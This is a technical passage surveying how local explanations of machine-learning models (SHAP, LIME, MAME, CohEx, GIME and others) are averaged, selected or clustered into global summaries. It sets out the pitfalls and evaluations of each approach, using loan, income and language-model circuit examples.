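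The chart shows no bar for loan length and a bar of ½ for income. But among real applicants, loan length completely determines the score, and income adds nothing. An analyst who trusted the chart would discard the only feature needed to predict the score, and would also be wrong to conclude that income is necessary.

The five combinations that never occur cause the problem. A SHAP calculation with enforced independence still runs the model on them, and the model's scores there can cancel the effect of loan length on real people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their examples with a linear program, an optimisation method that works here because SHAP values are linear in the model's outputs. The program required SHAP values to be zero wherever there were data, and maximised the difference between two outputs that should have been equal if the feature didn't matter. Exact cancellation is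 unlikely to arise by accident, but partial cancellation is more plausible because training constrains a model little where there are no data. A lender who wanted to hide a feature could also arrange cancellation deliberately.

#### The condition and the proof

The repair is to look at every combination of the feature values that occur, including combinations that no real person has. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero on all of these combinations if and only if the model ignores the feature there. The proof splits the SHAP value into two parts:

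$$\phi_i = A_i f - B_i f$$

A_i f is the weighted average of the expected outputs when we know feature i, and B_i f is the corresponding average when we don't. B_i f can't depend on feature i. If the SHAP value, A_i f − B_i f, is zero everywhere, then A_i f equals B_i f and can't depend on feature i either.

The proof must still show that the model itself, f, doesn't depend on feature i. To do this, it shows that we can reverse A_i, an operation that turns one function into another, without introducing any dependence on that feature. The average includes the case where we know every feature's value, so one of the terms in A_i is the unaltered model, with a weight of 1/d, where d is the number of features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a theorem about Lie algebras to write all the averaging operations as triangular matrices in the same basis. The unaltered model's term makes every diagonal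 entry of A_i positive, so A_i has an inverse, as does any triangular matrix with no zeros on its diagonal.

In practice, bars are small rather than exactly zero. For this case, Bhattacharjee and colleagues compute the SHAP values and their average on shuffled data, in which each feature varies independently. If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the feature's mean absolute SHAP value is at most ε, some function g that ignores the feature satisfies

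$$E\bigl[(f - g)^2\bigr] < d^2 \varepsilon$$

The d² arises because reversing A_i can magnify an error by a factor of up to d.

This guarantee is weak for models with many features. Guessing ½ for everyone gives a mean squared error of at most ¼, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(4d²). That is 0.0025 for ten features and about 0.00004 for the 79 in the mortality model. A better proof might improve the bound, but it couldn't remove the dependence on d. If we rescale the product of ten features to run from 0 to 1, each bar is 0.05 and dropping a feature causes an error of 0.25, which is five times the bar. With d features, the ratio is d/2.

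#### Shuffling the columns

The remedy takes a few lines of code. Before computing any SHAP values, the analyst shuffles each column of the data table separately, which breaks the links between features but keeps the values in each column. The SHAP software then runs as usual on the shuffled table. In the three-by-three example, the bar for loan length rises from 0 to ½, which keeps the analyst from wrongly discarding it. The bar for income stays at ½, so the method doesn't show that income is redundant.

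The guarantee also covers KernelSHAP, the most popular way to approximate SHAP values for an arbitrary model, which uses a weighted linear regression. The bound then has an extra term for the distance between KernelSHAP's average and the value that average approaches with unlimited data. The guarantee holds even if KernelSHAP is far from the true SHAP values, which is useful because nobody had proved how close it gets.

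The theorem's error is an average over the shuffled table, but an analyst wants to know the error for real people, who may occupy only a small part of that table. In the three-by-three example they occupy half, so the error for real applicants is at most twice the average. With ten two-valued features that always agree, real people would occupy two combinations out of 1,024, and the error for them could be 512 times the average. Removing features with SHAP is common, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues aimed to make the practice sound. They don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for this, since better methods exist.

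### Four summaries of the same attributions

If a single average loses so much, an obvious response is to show several. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, tried this with developers who already used explanation tools. Lundberg was one of the researchers. They ranked features by four statistics of the same SHAP values:

- the mean absolute value
- the range, from the lowest attribution to the highest
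- the typical range, from the 5th percentile to the 95th
- the share of people for whom the feature is among the top three

They computed these for a model of income trained on the Adult data and for a model of mortality risk trained on NHANES, a US health survey. In the income model, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had unusually high losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value, at 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a mean absolute value of 0.43 but was in the top three for 34%. The usual chart ranks capital gain above working hours, although each was outside the top three for most people and working hours made the top three more often.

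In the mortality model, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range. Only the white count also had a large typical range, which suggests that it affects a substantial group of people and that outliers explain much of the red count's range.

Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten developers. All of them used the mean absolute ranking somewhere in their work, although some knew that it could hide rare but influential features. Seven returned for a second interview of about an hour. Each saw a notebook with the standard bar chart and more detailed plots, and then a second notebook that added the other three rankings. The interviewers asked what the model had learned, how the developer would explain it to a non-expert, and what they would check next when debugging.

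Five of the seven developers looked for features whose rank changed between charts and used those changes to decide what to investigate. One traced the high position of capital gain to outliers. Another, working with the health data, found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, an implausible value that probably reflects missing or mistyped data. The extra charts also made the developers less sure of their earlier answers, as the researchers had hoped. The detailed plots in the first notebook had contained the same information but hadn't made them less confident.

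The study was small. Everyone saw the notebooks in the same order, so some of the added doubt could come from hearing the same questions twice. Several developers also said they might not have time to compare four charts at work. The examples from the two models don't depend on the interviews and are a stronger reason to look at more than one statistic.

### Averaging LIME weights for text

Text raises a further problem because most words are missing from most documents, so a word's average attribution must either count the documents without it or leave them out. *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) compared three ways of combining LIME weights. W_ij is the weight of word j in the explanation of document i.

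The first comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who used it to decide which explanations to show a user:

$$I_j^{\text{LIME}} = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$$

The first method sums a word's weights across documents, which favours common words. If "the" has a weight of 0.01 in 900 documents, its weights sum to 9. If "refund" has a weight of 0.5 in ten documents, its weights sum to only 5, so "the" ranks higher. The second method divides the sum by the number of documents in which the word has a non-zero weight. That gives "refund" 0.5 and "the" 0.01, but it lowers the score of a word that matters for one class and also appears with small weights in documents of other classes.

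The third method is meant for that case. It measures how evenly a word's importance is spread over the classes, using Shannon entropy H_j, and reduces the first score accordingly:

$$I_j^{H} = \left(1 - \frac{H_j - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right) I_j^{\text{LIME}}$$

A word whose weights all come from one class keeps its full score, while the word with the most even spread gets zero.

To test the three rankings, van der Linden and colleagues deleted words from each document in order of global importance and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. If x<sup>(k)</sup> is document x without its k highest-ranked words, the score is

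$$\text{AOPC}_K = \frac{1}{K+1} \sum_{k=0}^{K} \operatorname{avg}_x \bigl[f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\bigr]$$

A higher score means that the ranking found words the model relied on. The test used two neural networks. One classified the sentiment of 3,000 sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp with an accuracy of 0.85, and the other sorted about 20,000 newsgroup posts into 20 topics with an accuracy of about 0.75. Up to 20 words were deleted from each sentence and up to 50 from each post, and the results were compared with random deletion, averaged over five runs.

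The summed score did only slightly better than random deletion on both tasks. Its first few deletions, which should matter most, had no more effect than random ones. The plain average and the entropy-weighted score both did clearly better, with the plain average slightly ahead on sentiment and the entropy-weighted score further ahead on the newsgroup posts. This fits the reasoning behind entropy weighting, because with two classes, evidence against one is evidence for the other, but with 20 classes, an explanation covers only the predicted one.

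The result concerns how words are ranked within documents. A word that appears once and has a large weight can top the list of averages, and the test doesn't penalise this, because the word is deleted only from the document that contains it. A list of such words could be nearly useless as a summary for a human reader. The finding that carries over to such summaries is that the same local explanations can produce a good ranking or one barely better than chance, depending on the formula that combines them.

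### Errors that cancel and errors that stay

Averaging has a reputation for removing noise, and it does remove some. If KernelSHAP gives a slightly different attribution each time we run it on the same applicant, the average over many runs settles down. The order of operations matters, though. An importance chart takes absolute values first, and positive and negative errors can no longer cancel after that. Suppose that a feature's true SHAP value is zero for everyone, and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The bar then approaches

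$$E\,|\text{error}| = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

With σ = 0.05, the bar settles at about 0.04 no matter how many people we add. Averaging 25 runs per person before taking absolute values cuts it to 0.008.

Some random errors affect every applicant's explanation. Suppose the second lender's analyst draws 100 background records and happens to get 60 long loans and 40 short ones. The SHAP value of loan length is then 0.1 too low for every applicant. Explaining ten thousand more applicants doesn't help, but drawing a larger or fresh background sample does.

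#### Different explanations of one prediction

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much such choices matter for individual people. Explanation multiplicity occurs when repeated runs of the same procedure give substantially different explanations of the same case. In their example, a credit-risk model rejects an applicant with high confidence. One run of the explainer lists savings, employment and credit duration as the main reasons, while another run on the same model lists checking account status, existing credit lines and credit history.

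They separated two causes of variation by controlling the random numbers. They kept the trained model and redrew the background records to measure variation from the explainer. They held the explainer fixed and retrained the model to measure variation from the model. The tests covered six types of model and three datasets: income data on 45,960 people in Virginia, credit data on 988 German applicants, and data on 392 people in a diabetes study. KernelSHAP used 100 background records for the income and credit datasets and 50 for the diabetes dataset.

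For the two small datasets, most of the variation came from retraining, but for the income data, the models were fairly stable and most of the variation came from the explainer. The choice of measure also mattered, because the distance between two lists of attributions was often small even when the top three features changed a lot. Features with nearly equal attributions easily swap places. On the German credit data, for example, one feature clearly led and the next few were almost tied. Disagreement about the top three often approached the level of the researchers' randomised baselines, even for confident predictions.

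These results concern single predictions, and a dataset average should be steadier. Features with nearly equal averages can still swap places, so a ranking needs some measure of uncertainty. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) observes that the common global report ranks features by attribution size without a statistical summary of direction, uncertainty, fidelity or stability. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* says that no method existed for putting confidence intervals on the mean absolute or mean squared SHAP value, and provides estimators for them. These intervals show how much an average might change with a new sample, but not whether the SHAP value was the right thing to average.

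#### Disagreement between methods

That second kind of doubt is about bias, which more data doesn't remove. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain one prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on two tabular datasets, one of news text and one of images. They ran the sampling-based methods until the explanations stopped changing, or with far more samples than earlier work had recommended, so sampling noise can't explain much of the disagreement they found.

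For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news text, most pairs gave fewer than 10% of the top 11 words the same rank. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored large patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, but two of the gradient-based methods, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. When the researchers asked practitioners how they would settle such conflicts, 86% of responses amounted to either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or an admission that they didn't know.

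These differences remain in the chart after averaging. In the original loan model, the mean absolute SHAP value of loan length is ½. The mean absolute LIME slope is 1 with a very narrow neighbourhood and 0 when all applicants count equally. All three values are exact averages of correctly computed local explanations.

Correlated features have a similar effect. For the correlated applicants described earlier, enforcing independence gives both features a bar of 0.32, while tree traversal gives 0.5 to whichever feature the tree splits on first and 0.3 to the other. None of these calculations involves sampling, so more data would not remove the disagreement. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes conflicts between global explanations to these two causes, interactions and dependence between features, and reduces the conflicts by dividing the inputs into regions where one or both have less influence.

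Even independent features and perfect estimates don't guarantee a good local explanation. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that both LIME and Shapley values can fail under these conditions, in tests where the researchers knew which features mattered locally. The loan example shows how this might happen. Suppose the model approves salaried people if they want a long loan and self-employed people if they have a guarantor. A guarantor makes no difference to a salaried applicant, but the feature's SHAP value is +¼ or -¼. This value is correct by Shapley's definition, because knowing whether there is a guarantor changes the expected prediction until we know that the applicant is salaried. But an auditor who wants to know what could change this applicant's decision would count the nonzero value as an error, and the average includes that error for every salaried person.

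### The average as a screening tool

Defenders of the bar chart can reply that it shows where to look first, and that hardly anyone uses it as a complete account of a model. The developers whom Okeson and colleagues interviewed used it to check that the leading features made sense and to choose which ones to study in depth. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that researchers in published scientific work often mention discarding features by mean absolute SHAP value but are careful about doing it. They mostly use the average to select features for further analysis. One study of wastewater treatment picked the top four of 32 features for a closer look, and a study of physiological ageing picked the top 20 of 48.

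This reply resolves the problem of identical bars, because both features of the loan model would pass the screen and a dependence plot of one, coloured by the other, would then show the interaction. Disagreement between methods also matters less, since a screen needs only a rough ranking.

It is less convincing for features with short bars, because the analyst never examines them more closely. A feature that decides the outcome for 1% of people, or that matters only in combination with nine others, can rank too low to be examined. Ranking by range as well as by mean would catch the first kind, with little extra work, since the analyst already has the SHAP values. It would not catch the second kind, or the loan length in the three-by-three example, whose range is also zero. Shuffling the columns would catch loan length, but the analyst has to do it before computing the SHAP values.

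## Selecting and clustering local explanations

An analyst who distrusts averages can read whole explanations instead, but reading thousands of them would take too long. A summary can show a few explanations that represent the rest, or sort the explanations into groups and give one for each group. With both methods, the analyst also has to know which explanation applies to a new input, and researchers have mostly given this less thought than the choice of explanations.

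### Submodular pick

Ribeiro and colleagues published a selection method called submodular pick in the same paper as LIME. The user sets a budget, which is the number of explanations they are willing to read. The method puts the absolute LIME weights into a matrix W, with a row for each explained input and a column for each feature. Each feature's importance I<sub>j</sub> is the square root of its column sum, the same summed score that van der Linden and colleagues tested on text. A set V of explanations scores the total importance of the features that appear in it:

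$$c(V, W, I) = \sum_j \mathbf{1}\bigl[\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\bigr]\, I_j$$

Suppose that a lender has these four explanations and an auditor has time for two.

| Explanation | Income | Debt | Job | Guarantor | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Column sum | 4.00 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | |
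| Importance | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | |

Finding the best set is NP-hard, so the method builds a set greedily, adding the explanation that raises the score most at each step. It starts with explanation 1, which ties with explanation 4. Explanation 4 would then add nothing, explanation 3 would add 0.5 and explanation 2 would add 1, so the method picks explanation 2 and reaches a score of 4.5. Explanations 2 and 3 together would have covered all four features and scored 5. The score is submodular, meaning that an explanation never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one contained in it. For scores like this, the greedy method always reaches at least 1 - 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

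A feature counts as covered once one chosen explanation uses it, whatever the sign of its weight. In the loan example, every local surrogate has a slope of +1 or -1 for each feature. Choosing any one of the four therefore gives the full score and makes the other three look redundant, even though a long loan helps in two of them and hurts in the other two.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether the chosen explanations help people compare models. In a simulation, they added ten meaningless features linked to the outcome in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests with almost equal validation accuracy but test accuracy that differed by at least five points. A simulated user distrusted every meaningless feature that appeared in the explanations and chose the forest with fewer predictions that relied on those features. Across 800 runs,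 submodular pick did much better than choosing explanations at random when the user saw only a few.

People recruited online did a similar task, in which they read six explanations and compared two versions of the newsgroup classifier. One version scored 94.0% on the newsgroup test data but only 57.3% on new web pages about religion, while the other scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Submodular pick greatly improved people's ability to choose the version that did better on the web pages. In another experiment, people deleted words that seemed irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the classifier after each of three rounds. With submodular pick, people removed an average of 200 words, compared with 157 for random choice, and their classifiers did better on the web pages. A varied selection therefore makes faults easier to find. People were not asked to predict the model's output for a new input in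 any of these experiments.

### Proxies chosen by their predictions

The procedure in *ExplainReduce* selects explanations by how well they predict the black box's outputs, so it does not confuse opposite slopes. It applies every explanation to every record and measures the loss, meaning the error against the black box's output. An explanation covers a record if the loss is at most a tolerance ε. The user asks for k explanations, called proxies, and the procedure can maximise their coverage, minimise their average loss, or balance the two:

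$$U(S) = \lambda\, C(S, \varepsilon) + (1 - \lambda)\,\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}} - \mathcal{L}(S)}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}}$$

C is the share of records that at least one proxy in S covers. ℒ is the average loss when each record uses the proxy that fits it best, and the base value is the loss of a simple starting model. The researchers set λ to one half. Greedy selection has the same 63% guarantee here. For the loss, the guarantee applies to the achievable reduction.

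Each surrogate in the loan example is exactly right for three of the four kinds of applicant and wrong for the remaining kind, which is different for each surrogate. Any two surrogates together therefore cover every applicant with no loss. Submodular pick's criterion would have given no reason to add the second.

The researchers tried the procedure on twelve datasets with several kinds of local explanation. On the datasets they show in detail, five proxies chosen from 500 explanations imitated the black box on new data about as well as all 500, or better, and adding more proxies made little difference. The 500 could be a random sample, so the user did not have to explain every record. Selecting the proxies took seconds, while GLocalX took hundreds or thousands of seconds on the same hardware.

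Two case studies show what the proxies look like. The first used a synthetic dataset with four clusters, each following its own linear formula. The proxies' coefficients were close to the true ones, and most new records went to the right proxy. This was a favourable test because the data consisted of four linear pieces. In the second, a random forest classified simulated particle jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, as coming from a quark or a gluon. The four proxies were consistent with known physics. For example, wider jets are generally more gluon-like, and the proxy associated with the most clear-cut jets had high positive weights for two measures of width.

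### A tree from local to global explanations

A selection has one level of detail, and the user must choose its size. MAME (Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations), the method of Ramamurthy and colleagues, produces a whole tree. Its leaves are local explanations, its root is a single explanation for the dataset, and the levels between them explain groups of decreasing number and increasing size. The method fits all the explanations together by minimising

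$$\sum_i \Bigl[\sum_{z \in N_i} \psi(x_i, z)\bigl(f(z) - g(z)^{T}\theta_i\bigr)^2 + \alpha_i \lVert\theta_i\rVert_1\Bigr] + \beta \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, \lVert\theta_i - \theta_j\rVert_2$$

Here θ<sub>i</sub> holds the weights of the explanation for input x<sub>i</sub>. The function g only prepares the features, for instance by turning categories into numbers. The first term is LIME's loss on perturbed inputs near x<sub>i</sub>, and the second keeps the explanation short. The last term penalises differences between the explanations of linked inputs, and w<sub>ij</sub> sets the strength of each link.

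When β is zero, the links have no effect, so every explanation is an ordinary LIME explanation. Raising β pulls linked explanations together. Suppose two linked applicants have one weight each, 1.0 and 0.4, and moving a weight by δ adds δ² to the loss. The best weights are then 1.0 - β/2 and 0.4 + β/2, which meet at 0.7 when β reaches 0.6. From then on, the two applicants form one group. The algorithm raises β by 1% at a time and makes one round of updates at each value instead of solving the problem completely. This was about ten times as fast in a test on a small dataset. At the end, the algorithm refits an explanation for each group.

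In a preprint of the paper, Ramamurthy and colleagues sketch a proof that linked explanations never move apart as β grows. The argument works for the total distance over all links but not for each pair. For example, suppose five applicants have weights of 0, 1, 10, 10 and 10, and the second is linked to each of the others. At β = 1, the first two weights are 0.5 and 2, so the gap between them has grown from 1 to 1.5. The output is still a tree, because the algorithm never separates inputs once it has joined them.

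The result depends heavily on the links, which users can supply from their own knowledge. Otherwise, the method sorts the inputs by the black box's output and links neighbours in that order, on the assumption that similar predictions have similar explanations. The loan model violates this assumption because its two kinds of approved applicant have the same output but opposite slopes. The method would pull those two explanations together first, and the root would give both features a slope of zero.

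#### What the experiments found

The main comparison used five public datasets, with a random forest and a neural network for each. Ramamurthy and colleagues measured infidelity, which is the squared difference between the change in output that an explanation predicts and the actual change when an input moves from a baseline to its real values. They measured it on new inputs and averaged it over all levels of the tree. MAME had the lowest infidelity, or tied for it, in seven of the ten cases. Compared with submodular pick, it reduced infidelity by 34% for the neural networks and 11% for the forests. Compared with Two Step, a simpler method that clusters finished LIME explanations, the reductions were only 8% for the neural networks and 2% for the forests, so by this measure, fitting the explanations together is little better than clustering them afterwards.

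Each local explanation also used only ten perturbed inputs, compared with 15,000 in the simulations by Ribeiro and colleagues. LIME's explanations are noisy with so few inputs, and the noise probably hurt submodular pick most because that method never pools explanations.

MAME did much better than submodular pick and Two Step in a study with 30 data scientists. Each participant saw four group explanations from one method, then guessed the repayment probability a random forest would give each of ten loan applicants. The mean squared error was 0.033 with MAME and about 0.11 with each of the others, which corresponds to typical errors of 18 and 33 percentage points. Participants also had to match each applicant to the most similar group. They got 7.5 out of ten right with MAME, 2.9 with submodular pick and 0.7 with Two Step.

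Random guessing among four groups would score 2.5, so the people who saw Two Step's groups did far worse than chance. The correct group depended on how much each feature contributed to the forest's prediction for an applicant, but participants saw only the applicant's financial record. Two Step's groups may have looked most similar to the wrong applicants. The errors in guessed probability are better evidence for MAME because they don't depend on how the correct group was defined.

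An expert on oil pumps also examined a tree built from sensor readings at 2,500 wells. At a level with four groups, two contained the same type of pump from different sets of manufacturers, and the expert knew that these pumps behave differently depending on the set. When the researchers encoded the expert's grouping in the links, MAME reproduced it exactly. This is a weak test because the user supplied the grouping, but Two Step failed it with the same links.

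#### Memory and time

Because MAME fits every explanation at once, it needs a lot of memory. One pass of the algorithm takes time proportional to pn(p + n) for n inputs with p features, so doubling a large dataset roughly quadruples the time. The experiments ran on a machine with 64 GB of memory, except those on the largest dataset (5,871 short texts about air travel, with 128 features each), which ran on a machine with 250 GB. The researchers also cut a credit dataset from about 10,000 records to 1,000 to save time.

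The MAME paper reports that MAME took about two hours on the air travel data and submodular pick took about 48 hours. This comparison is misleading for someone who wants a single short list, because the researchers ran submodular pick to get selections of many sizes.

### Cohorts with explanations of their own

Grouping can also go wrong because a local explanation often depends on people outside the group. A SHAP value, for example, compares an applicant with background records from the whole population. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CohEx*, argue that the explanation of a cohort, their word for a group, should depend only on what the model does inside it. They want cohorts to have five properties:

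- **Generalisability:** the local explanations in a cohort are close to their average.
- **Conciseness:** there are few cohorts.
- **Disjointness:** the cohorts occupy separate parts of the input space.
- **Locality:** the explanation of a cohort stays the same if the model changes only outside it.
- **Stability:** repeated runs find similar cohorts, and adding one record to a cohort barely changes its explanation.

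They measure the first property by the spread of attributions within cohorts:

$$\frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{j} \sum_{x \in X_j} \bigl\lVert \omega(X_j, x) - e_j \bigr\rVert^2$$

The attributions ω(X<sub>j</sub>, x) use only the records in cohort X<sub>j</sub> as background, and e<sub>j</sub> is their average. To test locality, the researchers replace some of the model's outputs outside a cohort with random ones and measure how much the cohort's explanation changes.

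The algorithm chooses k random records as centres and assigns every record to the nearest one. It recomputes the local explanations within each cohort, then adds or removes centres to reduce the spread, and repeats both steps until the spread stops falling. The process may never settle, because changing the cohorts changes the explanations, which in turn changes the best cohorts. The researchers therefore stop it after a set number of rounds without improvement, try several random starts and keep the best result.

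Suppose that the loan model's cohorts are salaried and self-employed applicants. Employment never varies within a cohort, so its SHAP value is zero and loan length gets the full +1 or -1. The published formula averages these values to zero, as does any signed mean of SHAP values under enforced independence when the explained people also serve as the background. Absolute values avoid this problem, and Meng and colleagues may have used them, but they don't say so. Both cohorts would then have an explanation of 1 for loan length and 0 for employment, with no spread. This would show that loan length decides everything within a cohort, but not that it works in opposite directions in the two. The measure also wouldn't favour the split, because a single cohort of all applicants would have absolute values of one half for each feature, again with no spread.

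Meng and colleagues compared four methods on a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. VINE clusters by explanation alone, so a cohort can contain very different records. REPID splits the records with a small tree. A third method clusters once, as CohEx does, but does not recompute the explanations. Lower numbers are better in every column except agreement between runs.

| Method | Spread within cohorts | Change when the model changes elsewhere | Agreement between runs | Change when a record is added |
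|---|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 0.66 | 3.60 | 80% | 3.08 |
| REPID | 1.16 | 2.53 | 100% | 2.11 |
| Clustering once | 0.48 | 3.19 | 39% | 2.60 |
| CohEx | 0.32 | 0.50 | 44% | 0.10 |

CohEx's large advantage in locality is expected from its design. Its smaller spread is less impressive, because recomputing the explanations changes the numbers whose spread is measured. Its weakness is low agreement between runs. On a scale where 100% means identical cohorts and 0% means no more overlap than chance, CohEx scored 44% here and 33% on a model that recognises handwritten digits. Two analysts could therefore explain the same model with quite different cohorts, each with a stable explanation.

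### Clusters of image heatmaps

Before these methods, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used clustering to look for faults in image classifiers in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They explained each prediction with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the model and divides it among the pixels to produce a heatmap of where the evidence came from. Their method, SpRAy, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and groups them by spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix. A large gap between successive eigenvalues suggests how many distinct groups there are, and a person then examines the groups.

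One classifier recognised horses partly by a source tag, a copyright mark in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs. The researchers first noticed this in individual heatmaps. SpRAy then found it across the dataset by grouping the heatmaps into four clusters: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. The two tag clusters represent the same strategy and differ only in where the tag appears, so there can be more clusters than strategies. To confirm the fault, the researchers pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, and the prediction changed from car to horse.

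That classifier was an older type of model, but the discovery that depended on clustering was about a neural network trained on the same photographs. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding, usually plain blue like the sky, that software had added to make the pictures square. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed that the cluster reflected something the network used.

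### Grouping the explanations of language models

Averaging causes a similar problem in research on language models. A circuit is a small set of a model's components, and the connections between them, that is supposed to carry out a task. To find one, researchers usually score every connection on many prompts, average the scores and keep the connections with the highest averages. This requires access to the model's internals, so it does not work on a black box.

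Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show that the average can blend different mechanisms with no sign that anything is wrong. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two tasks, adding numbers and tracking which object is in which box. Their measure of fidelity, called faithfulness, is 1 if the circuit alone matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit.

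| Prompts used to find the circuit | Fidelity on addition | Fidelity on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | -0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed prompts does well on both tasks, so its fidelity does not show that it combines two mechanisms. This is visible in its connections, of which 28% occur in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither.

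The same thing can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked for the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the circuits did, and in seven pairs, neither did. One-way success is hard to interpret, because one mechanism might contain the other or the two might only overlap. The clearest drop was in the box task, where one model's circuit for questions about the first object had a fidelity of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

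To address this, Rai and colleagues cluster the prompts by their connection scores before averaging, then find a circuit for each cluster. The clustering doesn't use task or variant labels. Across the four tasks and three models, the clusters' circuits had distinct patterns of fidelity. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms that need further testing, which seems right since SpRAy split one strategy into two. *ADAG* (2026) also clusters attributions over many prompts, but it groups the model's components instead of the prompts.

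### Which explanation applies to a new input?

Submodular pick does not define the region of inputs that each selected explanation covers. When Ramamurthy and colleagues needed an explanation for a new input, they used that of the nearest selected example. For MAME, they find the nearest training example and use the explanation of its group at the chosen level of the tree. *ExplainReduce* states that local explanations have no obvious mapping to unseen inputs, and also uses the nearest training example.

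As in ordinary clustering, which example is nearest depends on how we scale the features. In raw units, a 30-year-old who earns 40,000 a year is much closer to a 60-year-old who earns 41,000 than to a 31-year-old who earns 45,000. Rescaling the features can reverse this, and the user can't determine the right scale from the explanations alone.

A result from the Adult income data suggests that it matters which local explanation is assigned to each record. On new records, a single linear model fitted to the whole dataset imitated the black box better than even the full set of local explanations, but on the training records the local explanations did better. For a training record, the procedure can compare each explanation's prediction with the black box's output and assign the best one, but for a new record it has to rely on distance. Poor assignment may therefore explain the reversal, although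 local explanations that overfit their own neighbourhoods could also produce it.

CohEx comes closest to giving a usable region, since a new applicant belongs to the cohort with the nearest centre. The user still has to calculate distances, and the boundaries may change between runs. Meng and colleagues suggest that future versions could define cohorts by rules, which a person could check without a computer.

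Clusters of heatmaps or connection scores give the user even less guidance, because we can't place a new photograph or prompt in a cluster until we have run the model on it and explained the output. The same is true of the groups that Lundberg and colleagues form from SHAP values. These clusters can help an analyst find faults, but a reader can't use them to predict how the model will treat a new case. Gao and colleagues' method, GIME, addresses this problem by learning each explanation together with the inputs it covers.

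## Learning group explanations together with the regions where they hold

Gao and colleagues start from two user needs, which are to get a faithful picture of the whole model from a limited number of explanations and to predict the model's output for an input that nobody has explained yet. To make that prediction, users must know which explanation to use. Gao and colleagues relate these needs to a theory of how people encode, store and retrieve information. A local explanation helps with encoding, a short list helps with storage, and a clearly marked region helps with retrieval. Submodular pick and MAME shorten the list, but users must still find the region by similarity. GIME (Groupwise Model-agnostic Explanation) jointly fits K linear explanations and K regions, where K is the number of explanations the user is willing to read.

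### From a list of members to a region

The obvious way to get K explanations is to sort the training inputs into K groups and fit one explanation to each. Let o<sub>ik</sub> be 1 if input x<sub>i</sub> is in group k and 0 otherwise. We then choose the groups and the weights θ<sub>k</sub> to minimise LIME's loss, summed over all the groups:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i} o_{ik} \sum_{x' \in N(x_i)} \omega(x_i,x')\bigl(f(x') - \theta_k^{T}x'\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{k}\Omega(\theta_k)$$

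N(x<sub>i</sub>) is the set of perturbed inputs near x<sub>i</sub>, and ω and Ω are LIME's distance weight and complexity penalty. If K equals the number of inputs, the method gives the ordinary LIME explanations. With a smaller K, each explanation covers many inputs, and the method optimises its fidelity over all of them.

This meets only the first demand, because the o<sub>ik</sub> exist only for the training inputs. Suppose a summary of the loan model consists of the explanations A and -A, with a list of the past applicants who belong to each. A new applicant is on neither list. To check which explanation fits this applicant better, we would need the black box's decision, which is what the summary is supposed to predict.

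GIME replaces the list with a formula that uses only the applicant's features. Each explanation gets a probability distribution over inputs, p(x | ψ<sub>k</sub>), where ψ<sub>k</sub> holds the parameters of its region. If all groups are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that input x<sub>i</sub> belongs to group k:

$$p_{ik} = \frac{p(x_i \mid \psi_k)}{\sum_{k'} p(x_i \mid \psi_{k'})}$$

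These probabilities take the place of the o<sub>ik</sub>, and the objective becomes

$$\min_{\Theta,\Psi}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i} p_{ik} \sum_{x' \in N(x_i)} \omega(x_i,x')\bigl(f(x') - \theta_k^{T}x'\bigr)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_{k}\Omega(\theta_k) + \lambda_2\,\Omega(\Psi)$$

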